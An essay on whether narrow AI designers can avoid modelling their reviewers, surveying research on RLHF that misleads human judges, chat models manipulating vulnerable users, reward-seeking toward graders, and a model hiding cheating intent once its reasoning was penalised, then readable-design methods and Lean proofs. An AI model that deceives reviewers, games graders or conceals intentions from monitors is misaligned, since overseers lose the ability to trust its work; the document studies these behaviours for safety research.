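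Hiding information about people does not stop a system from learning about them through the answers used to train it. Training a system to answer people's questions shows it how they categorize things and what they infer from what they see. An engineer who answers 5,000 questions about brackets reveals which loads she considers, even to a designer that has never read anything about engineers. The earlier limits on how much information feedback can carry also apply to her answers, but they can still carry more than enough to list her blind spots.

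Christiano objected more broadly that safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts secret from an increasingly capable system. Security engineers call this security through obscurity and distrust it. A good cipher stays secure even if an attacker knows everything about how it works except the key. He was more hopeful about including other AI systems in the training process to make it too complex to predict, which he compared to hiding a key. He concluded that hiding information was probably not a good way to avoid the instrumental policy, and preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people well. But he accepted that hiding information defeated his particular arguments for why the problem was hard, and said he might return to it if other approaches failed.

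He was asking whether hiding information would make a system honest. STEM AI requires only that the designer be poorly equipped to deceive, so his assessment is a stronger objection to relying on secrecy alone than to using it as one of several precautions. A designer that never answers questions would also reveal less, but reviewers would lose one of their best ways of finding faults.

### What training on approval did to reviewers

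*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to score well with a reward model. The researchers used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. People judged output from before and after the training, on 250 questions for each task. The 35 people who judged the answers about passages had three minutes per question. The ten student programmers who judged the programs had ten minutes per question and could run the code.

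| Task and source of reward | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, people's general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People's approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, readers ended up wrong more often than a coin toss would be. In the earlier audit example, where half of the designs are good and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones, if the share of bad designs that pass rose from 41% to 65%, the share of approved designs that are good would fall from about 69% to 58%. The sizes of the effects may not hold elsewhere, because the models were weak by current standards and the reviewers were short of time, but the effects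 appeared even though nobody had tried to make the models misleading.

The programming result is the most relevant to a narrow designer, because no person judged any output during that training. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

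The choice of tests therefore provided the only new information about reviewers. A program with a fault that the easy tests missed received the same reward as a correct one, so training did not discourage such faults. The model could become harder to review without predicting anyone's beliefs, although it had been trained on plenty of human text and may have used it.

Average error rates can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others well. A reviewer who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. A designer with many customers might similarly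 learn which of them test their brackets for vibration. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment did not measure the effect on people.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is whatever scores a system's output, whether a person, a reward model or a set of software tests. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a system that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour. In an example from the group's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a model answered 4 when a user wanted a random odd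 number but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbook pages that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI systems behaved, so the models had no examples of AI behaviour to copy. Telling a model directly what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may recognise a test and respond with what the testers seem to want.

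A single belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. In one copy the grader prefers a feature f and some other party, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other copy these preferences are reversed. The measure is

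grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other party. The researchers measured the gap at four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. The tests covered three harmless matters of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. On average across the tasks, the gap grew during training whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of these other parties conflicted, the model's choice between them changed much less during training, so the later stages had not just become more responsive to any preference they had read about.

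The researchers then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the job | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded, from honesty to finishing the job, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by nearly 70 at the late one. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which lowered the rate to 9%. A developer who saw only the lower rate might have thought the model trustworthy. A second task, about falsifying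 reports, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also compared ordinary models with versions that had learned to cheat on coding tests through training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one style choice, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the cheating one.

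The evidence that sensitivity to scoring grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended belief. The grader in the documents was automatic, so the results show growing sensitivity to a scoring process, which need not involve people. But if the scoring process is an engineer's approval, a system that tracks it has to predict what the engineer will approve.

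### Why such habits spread

Redwood Research describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever patterns inside a network led to a rewarded action. Some of these patterns are narrow habits, such as picking up rubbish when rubbish is near. Others are what it calls motivations, which favour any action the system predicts will lead to a certain result. A motivation to seek reward can therefore lead to rewarded actions in tasks that have nothing else in common.

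Researchers have begun to describe this process with equations from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, for instance, uses the Price equation. If selection is the only thing acting, the equation reduces to

change in the average of trait s = covariance of w and s,

where w is the factor by which training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output, scaled so that its average is 1. Suppose that half of a designer's reports contain a reassuring sentence, and that training multiplies the frequency of those reports by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so the share of reassuring reports rises from 50% to 55%. The calculation is the same whether the sentence wins reviewers over or just happens to appear in reports on good brackets.

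*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a system that is only a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions, with no model of its grader or of anything else. The reward depended on the quality of the action. During training, a trait correlated with quality became more common, and one with a negative correlation became rarer.

How fast a behaviour spreads depends partly on how common it already is. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares predictions with results across 318 training runs, each batch of training changes the logarithm of a behaviour's weight by

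Δθ = κη × π × Ā.

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant of the training method. If a designer adds a reassuring sentence to 40% of its reports and a misleading diagram to 2%, and both have the same average advantage, the sentence initially gains 20 times as much per batch. Predictions that used both starting frequency and advantage were more accurate.

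*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a more general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reasoning about reward becomes dominant if the training is varied enough, even if such reasoning is very rare at first.

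The formula from the Beam report suggests why. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task equally. A trick that helps with only one kind can gain from 1% of the batches, while a habit of working out what the grader wants can gain from all of them. If the two are equally useful where they apply, the habit could start 100 times rarer than the trick and still gain just as fast. A designer trained only on alloys would gain less from this habit than one trained on physics, chemistry and engineering with a different grader for each. Restricting a designer to one narrow field may therefore help even if the system keeps some knowledge of people.

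### Detecting a model of the reader

To look for a reader model inside a network, developers can use a probe, a small program that learns to read one fact from the network's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a chat version of Llama 2. The probes could read the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and altering these estimates changed the model's answers. An engineering firm might similarly use probes to test whether its AI designer distinguishes a welding specialist from a vibration specialist.

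Developers have since used the same approach to look for representations of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the model was using the information.

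A probe may miss whatever its developers did not train it to find. Wen and colleagues tried one that had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at detecting deliberately planted faults in another model's programs. It did no better than chance on the faults that arose by themselves in their own experiment. Reviewers' blind spots pose a similar problem. Training a probe for "this reviewer overlooks vibration" requires labelled examples, and a team that could supply them would already know about the blind spot.

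A more general test would train a second system to extract any facts about people from the designer. Christiano's concern was that if the second system can learn about people for itself, its right answers do not show that the designer held the information. If it has little time or computing power to learn, it may be unable to read information that the designer does hold. Information theory avoids this problem by measuring facts that vary at random and that the second system cannot observe, but varying the facts about people would mean repeating the training in a world where people are different, which nobody can do. Developers could do this on a small scale with artificial reviewers. They might train ten designers with reviewers that miss bad welds and ten with reviewers that miss vibration, then see whether a probe can tell the two groups apart.

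It may be simpler to change only which reviewer the AI designer expects and compare the results. A developer could ask it to design the same bracket twice, naming a different specialist as the reviewer each time, and test both brackets on a vibration table. The designer may reasonably adapt its report to the reader, but the two brackets should be equally strong.

Tests that don't mention a grader can miss behavior that depends on one. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on ethical tests unrelated to grading. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do.

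Developers may not be able to train such behaviour away safely, even once they find it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model revealed that intention less often but went on cheating. They recommend against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. The model learned to avoid the penalised admissions without needing a detailed picture of its reader. Reviewers who mark down a designer for describing its doubtful steps could have the same effect.

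Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, has applied the penalty to internal signals instead. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company used probes to reward models for reaching an answer in the right way. This sharply reduced cheating in models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. Goodfire expects larger models to have clearer internal signals, but they may also learn to cheat in ways the probe does not detect. MacDermott raised this concern about making a detector part of the training objective. Developers who train on one probe would benefit from keeping another for testing.

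### What could carry over to a designer without human text

All the language models in these experiments had learned from human text before anyone rewarded them for winning approval, and some of the results probably depend on that. The reading models had to produce arguments that people found convincing, which would be very hard for a system that had never seen an argument. Højmark and colleagues' method needs a model that can read memos and apply them to its work. A designer that takes in only loads and dimensions cannot acquire beliefs from memos, though it could still adapt to the quirks of whatever scores its designs.

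The programming result could carry over more easily, since it requires only a check that misses certain faults and a system that sometimes produces them. Suppose engineers approve brackets based on static strength, and training also rewards low weight. Thin brackets that crack under vibration would then score better than sound ones, and training would favour them even if the designer had no information about people beyond its score. Targeting particular customers would take slightly more information, but specifications could supply it, because customers who ask for a vibration certificate presumably check for vibration.

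A designer with no knowledge of people has some protection, because training cannot reward behaviour that never occurs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that could stay with a key, which usually worked, or switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 of the decisions in the models' original training data was a switch, the models learned to switch in nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Tactics that require a detailed understanding of people might disappear in the same way from a designer that hardly ever produced them.

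A designer doesn't need such understanding to produce parts that crack under vibration, so an ignorant one could produce them often enough for training to favour them. A behaviour can also spread to settings where it has never succeeded. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. If a designer had gained reward from a fault that reviewers missed in its pump brackets, it might therefore put the same fault into shelf brackets, even if it had never been rewarded for designing those.

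## Readable designs from fixed conventions, simple forms and inspection

Developers can try to get readable designs without giving the AI designer feedback from readers. They can fix the form of its output in advance, reward it for leaving out unnecessary parts, or let it produce whatever works and study the result themselves. Its score then depends only on the object it designs and perhaps on a rule that people wrote beforehand.

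### Programs as the output language

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) both produce their discoveries as computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. In each round, a language model alters some of the better programs, and AlphaEvolve runs the new versions and scores them automatically. The highest scorers form the basis of later rounds.

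The Zarankiewicz problem, the subject of *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), suits this approach. In a simple version, the goal is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones without any two rows both having ones in the same two columns. A textbook solution for a 25-by-25 grid has 125 ones. Written out, it is a list of 625 digits, but a program can generate it from one rule. The program labels each row with a pair of numbers (x, y) and each column with a pair (a, b), all from 0 to 4, and puts a one wherever y and ax + b leave the same remainder after division by 5.

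A computer can check the grid in either form, but the rule also lets a mathematician see why the grid works. Each row is a point, each column is a line, and two points never share more than one line. She can also see that 7 or 11 would work in place of 5.

The FunSearch team described readability as an advantage of searching for programs, which tend to be easier to interpret than bare solutions because they describe how to solve a problem. Google DeepMind similarly said that engineers can read and debug the rule AlphaEvolve found for scheduling work in its data centres, as they would other code. These are the developers' own observations and do not measure how well readers understood the programs. The advantage is also smaller when AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution instead of constructing one directly, which is how the mathematicians in the 2025 study mainly used it.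 A reader can then follow how the program searched for a grid without having an explanation of the 625 digits it found.

The language model contributes its existing ability to write and reason about code. This kind of search doesn't train it on the problem, so neither the scores nor anyone's opinion of the programs changes its parameters. But it learned to write code from people, and it picked up habits of naming, layout and commenting that help human readers. The programs are therefore readable partly because the language model already had a model of people. The search does nothing to maintain this readability, since the score depends only on what a program does. For example, a comment that was true of one program may remain after a change that makes it false.

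People also give the system information directly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that users give AlphaEvolve a plain-language description of the problem and a simple starting program. Experts then spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Most of what they passed on was probably about mathematics, but a fixed output language does not limit what else the description may contain.

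Some versions of the search also track features of each program, such as length and code complexity, to keep the population varied, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). With that record, a team could choose a 20-line program that scores 97 over a 300-line program that scores 98 without asking anyone which was clearer.

### Removing parts from quantum experiments

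*Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) describes Theseus, a program that simplifies its designs as part of the search. Theseus designs experiments that put several photons (particles of light) into a chosen joint state. An earlier program had needed tens of thousands of hours of computing time to find a useful design. It produced long sequences of optical components, and physicists took weeks or even months to work out why they succeeded.

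Theseus represents an experiment as a graph. Each point is a path a photon can take, and each line is a possible pair of photons in the two paths it joins. The line's colours show the photons' internal states, such as their polarisation, and its weight shows how strongly that pair contributes. To find out what happens when every detector registers one photon, a physicist lists all the sets of lines that touch each point exactly once. Multiplying the weights in a set gives the size of its contribution to that outcome.

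The program starts with every possible line and adjusts the weights to minimise

L = (1 − F) + α × (|ω₁| + |ω₂| + …).

F is the fidelity, which is 1 if the experiment produces exactly the target state. The ωs are the weights, and α, which is less than 1, controls the penalty for large ones. Once F is above 0.95 and the weights are small enough, Theseus removes a line and optimises again. It repeats this until it can no longer find an adequate solution with fewer lines.

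Suppose the target is a state in which four photons are either all in state 0 or all in state 1. The starting graph has 24 lines, which form 48 sets that touch every point exactly once. Four lines are enough, and a physicist can check by eye that they form only two such sets, one for all photons in state 0 and one for all in state 1.

A harder target was the equivalent state for six photons with three possible internal states each. The starting graph has 135 lines and 10,935 sets. Earlier work had proved that experiments of this kind could not produce the state perfectly without additional photons. Theseus found a design that gives

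ω|000000⟩ + ω|111111⟩ + ω|222222⟩ + ω³|110220⟩.

The first three terms are the target and the fourth is unwanted. Lowering ω from 1 to 0.1 cuts the unwanted term from a quarter of the results to about 0.003%, although the target state also appears only a hundredth as often. Krenn and colleagues could see that this works because the unwanted term depends more heavily on the weakened lines than the others do. They extended the idea to more photons and more internal states without any further computation. This met a test they took from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

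A later version of the program produced the collection in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022). The evidence that the designs are readable comes largely from physicists who helped to develop the notation, so it doesn't show how well an outsider could read them. The method may also leave unnecessary lines in a design. *Design of quantum optical experiments with logic artificial intelligence* (2021) notes that Theseus can get trapped in solutions that small changes cannot improve. A physicist might then look for a purpose in lines that don't have one. Still, Theseus uses no training data, so people influence it only through the target, the notation and the rule about removing lines.

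### Inspecting what a system has learned

A system may also produce no designs for people to review. In a proposal called microscope AI, which Hubinger described alongside STEM AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data. They use transparency tools to check that it only predicts and does not search for ways to achieve a goal. They then use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and make the decisions themselves. Metallurgists, for example, would look inside the model for what it uses to predict cracking, then use that knowledge to design an alloy themselves.

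Nobody rewards such a model for its explanations, so this part of the process teaches it nothing about readers. Hubinger instead questioned whether prediction can be separated from optimisation, since a model that can answer "which heat treatment would make this steel strongest?" may have to search for the best treatment. He also worried that a model might start to optimise, and to deceive, before the tools could detect it. He thought the approach could work well for a few important decisions, but not for fine motor control or for large numbers of minor decisions where a person's time would cost too much.

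Researchers have used chess to test the last step, in which people learn from what a system has learned. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself. It would fail Hubinger's requirement that the model only predict, because it searches for winning moves. AlphaZero never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its network. A system can therefore share concepts with people because it works on the same problem, without learning from them.

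Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already share. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rated lower. For each candidate concept, they solved

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

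Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. The vector v picks out a pattern that is at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps the pattern simple. For concepts that AlphaZero avoided, the researchers reversed the inequality.

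The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages. The researchers had also compared the two sets of games to decide which layers of the network to search, but AlphaZero itself learned nothing from the human games.

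Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next, they studied the lines AlphaZero chose for those puzzles, without verbal explanation, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
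| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

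Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and no comparison group attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, although players at that level already do so. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a concept that one player apparently failed to learn, which involved valuing space above recovering lost material. He found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before he was taught the concept, but afterwards rejected its move in another because his opponent could keep the extra material.

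A further difficulty for reviewers is that the study measured agreement with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than human players and anyone can test a plan by playing it out. But an engineer who learned to predict an AI designer's choices in the same way might also learn to agree with its mistakes. She might also find it hard to explain or dispute what she had learned, since the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly in words.

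### Radio chips that nobody can read

Some designs work well but are hard even for specialists to understand. Radio chips contain small metal structures that shape and combine signals. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026) explains that engineers traditionally build these from textbook templates, each with a single known function. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton developed a method that needs no templates, in work that includes a 2024 paper by Karahan and colleagues. The engineer specifies how signals at each frequency should pass through or reflect, and AI finds a metal pattern that does this. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes using this approach to design amplifiers.

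Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, reports that one amplifier's layout resembled a QR code. Prototypes still beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The engineers could check the designs by building them and measuring the signals. Researchers have also built and measured parts for chips that use light. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* describes mirrors about 11 micrometres long, designed by an algorithm, that reflected up to 98.5% of the light in tests.

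Keeping people out of the design process does not make the resulting design easier to understand. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a University of Southern California method that uses guided trial and error with simulated physics, without training data or a neural network. The method has almost no information about people, so a good measurement of one of its chips is close to an independent audit. But nothing in the search favours a layout that an engineer can follow.

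A measurement also covers only the conditions of the test. An engineer who knows the theory behind a template can estimate how it will behave at another temperature or frequency. With a layout that looks like a QR code, she has to simulate it or measure it again. The 2026 study of pixelated layouts tests whether language models can translate them into equivalent circuits, which are simpler diagrams that behave the same way. The layouts contain islands of metal and tiles that touch only at their corners, so it is hard to tell what connects to what. An engineer could check a translation by simulating the diagram and comparing the results with measurements of the chip.

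### Conventions as hand-written human models

All the readable designs in these examples depend partly on information about people. Programming languages suit programmers, and Krenn and colleagues wanted a notation that physicists could interpret. A rule that no routine may exceed 50 lines reflects the fact that people lose track of longer ones. A sceptic could say that developers who use such rules have still included a human model by writing it by hand, as roboticists did when they gave their robots a simple model of an observer.

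This is true, but the model is very small. Choosing one rule out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits of information, mainly that readers have limited time and memory. That applies to nearly every reader, and it would not help a designer discover that engineers tend to forget about vibration.

A fixed rule is also not affected by what reviewers miss. If reviewers approve brackets that crack under vibration, training on their verdicts rewards such brackets. A designer scored on measured strength and number of parts would get the same score whether or not reviewers noticed the cracks.

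This protection lasts only as long as the rule stays fixed. If a team revises its conventions every time a reviewer overlooks something, the revisions gradually become a record of what reviewers overlook. The rule may also draw on knowledge the designer already has. For Theseus, "use fewer lines" is only an instruction about a graph, but a language model told to "write readable code" draws on everything it has learned from programmers about what confuses and reassures them.

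### Where fixed rules fail

Code can follow every convention and still mislead. Suppose a system searches for a program to remove noise from telescope images and finds a ten-line routine called "remove_noise", with a clear comment on each step. The routine deletes everything below a certain brightness. It got a perfect score because the scoring images contained no faint galaxies, but it will erase real galaxies from new images. Stricter style rules would not prevent this, and the tidy code might make a reviewer less suspicious. *CVEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that searches for scientific image-processing methods, warns that such searches can fit their development data too closely unless developers also test the results on held-back data. Here, held-back images would expose the fault only if some of them contained faint galaxies.

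Simplification can do harm when the score leaves out something important. If a pump bracket has a rib that stops it vibrating, and the tests use only steady loads, the rib will seem to contribute nothing. A program that removes unnecessary parts will delete it, and the new bracket will be easier to understand but more likely to crack. Theseus avoids this problem to the extent that fidelity covers what physicists want from the experiment. Few engineering specifications are so complete, and a simplicity rule would tend to remove backup parts that matter only in an emergency.

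Other designs have no parts that can be removed. An engineer could delete the tiles of a radio chip one by one and simulate each result. If every deletion spoiled the signal, this method could not simplify the layout. A layout of 16 by 16 tiles contains 32,640 pairs that might affect each other, far too many for a person to keep in mind. The engineer could go back to templates and accept a worse chip, which would be another form of legibility tax, or approve the better chip based on measurements. Measurements may well be enough for an amplifier, because instruments can record most of what its specification requires. They would be a weaker basis for approving a bridge whose design was equally hard to understand, because nobody can test a bridge against every storm and load it will meet in a hundred years.

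## Proof checkers and tests in place of human readers

Unlike a measurement, a mathematical proof covers every case its theorem describes, and a computer can check it step by step. If a narrow designer can do without human readers anywhere, it should be in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems produced enough new mathematics to show what people still have to read.

### How a proof assistant replaces a reader

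A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof written in a precise language resembling computer code. AI developers mostly use one called Lean. One statement it can check is that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. This is true for n = 0, and moving from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is a multiple of 6 because either n or n + 1 is even. In a formal version of this proof, Lean checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. It would also accept a clumsy proof of 10,000 lines if every step were valid.

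Someone who wants to use the theorem has to read only the statement and the definitions of the terms in it. She should also have Lean list what the proof assumes, because an author can add axioms or mark a missing step with the keyword "sorry". In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) count a Lean result as a proof only if it uses no "sorry" and no axioms beyond three standard ones. They recommend separating an untrusted program that finds a proof from a small, trusted one that checks it. A mistake by the untrusted program may then make the check fail but cannot get a false statement accepted.

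Formal proofs relieve what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a trust bottleneck. Mathematicians can't check every result they rely on, so most trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. They can trust a formal proof regardless of who wrote it.

What the author knows about the reader also no longer matters. Developers can train a prover on Lean's verdicts alone, and this outcome feedback contains almost no information about people. Even a prover with full information about Lean's rules cannot get an invalid proof accepted, whereas an independent audit normally depends on the ignorance of whoever is being audited. Trained verifiers lack this protection because a prover can learn their mistakes.

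Like other software, Lean has bugs. Commenters on the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) disagreed about how much this matters. One had heard that the bugs are so rare that they appear only in examples built to trigger them. Another thought that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find such an example. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written program would reduce this risk.

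Until recently, the main obstacle to formalising proofs was labour. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a 40-hour week. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, a 166-page paper would take 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours. In September 2026 an AI system formalised a paper of that length in 17 hours. One of Cook's readers estimated that the computing cost one or two million dollars, about a tenth of what the human labour would have cost.

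### The two versions of the Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. About 10,000 AI agents working at once took 88 hours to prove that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. Another model then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean. OpenAI published both the written paper and the Lean proof.

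According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check immediately gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but they were still trying to follow the argument weeks later. Computational Complexity observed that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow.

In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the written proof and the Lean code contain different arguments. One lemma in the written proof controls m derivatives (rates of change) of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result uses m + 5, so it proves less. The written proof adds up terms that shrink with the third power of a frequency, the smallest whole-number power that gives a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.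 Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure by a different method.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier-Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Bastounis and colleagues say only that Lean has not checked the paper's argument, not that the argument is wrong.

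They illustrate such a mismatch with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

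A narrow designer could also supply a formal proof for the checker and a readable explanation for its reviewers, but the guarantee would come only from the proof. The explanation could still mislead people in all the usual ways, and reviewers might trust it more than usual because it came with a proof. Writing it well would also require knowledge of its readers, which the designer did not need for the proof.

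### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. OpenAI said in its repository that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, gives the count as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 41.7%. The missing three are presumably the ones OpenAI had withdrawn by then. OpenAI said it would keep adding Lean proofs.

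At the time of the release, more than half of the manuscripts had no formal proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for the rest matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but Lean would reject the step that depends on it. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

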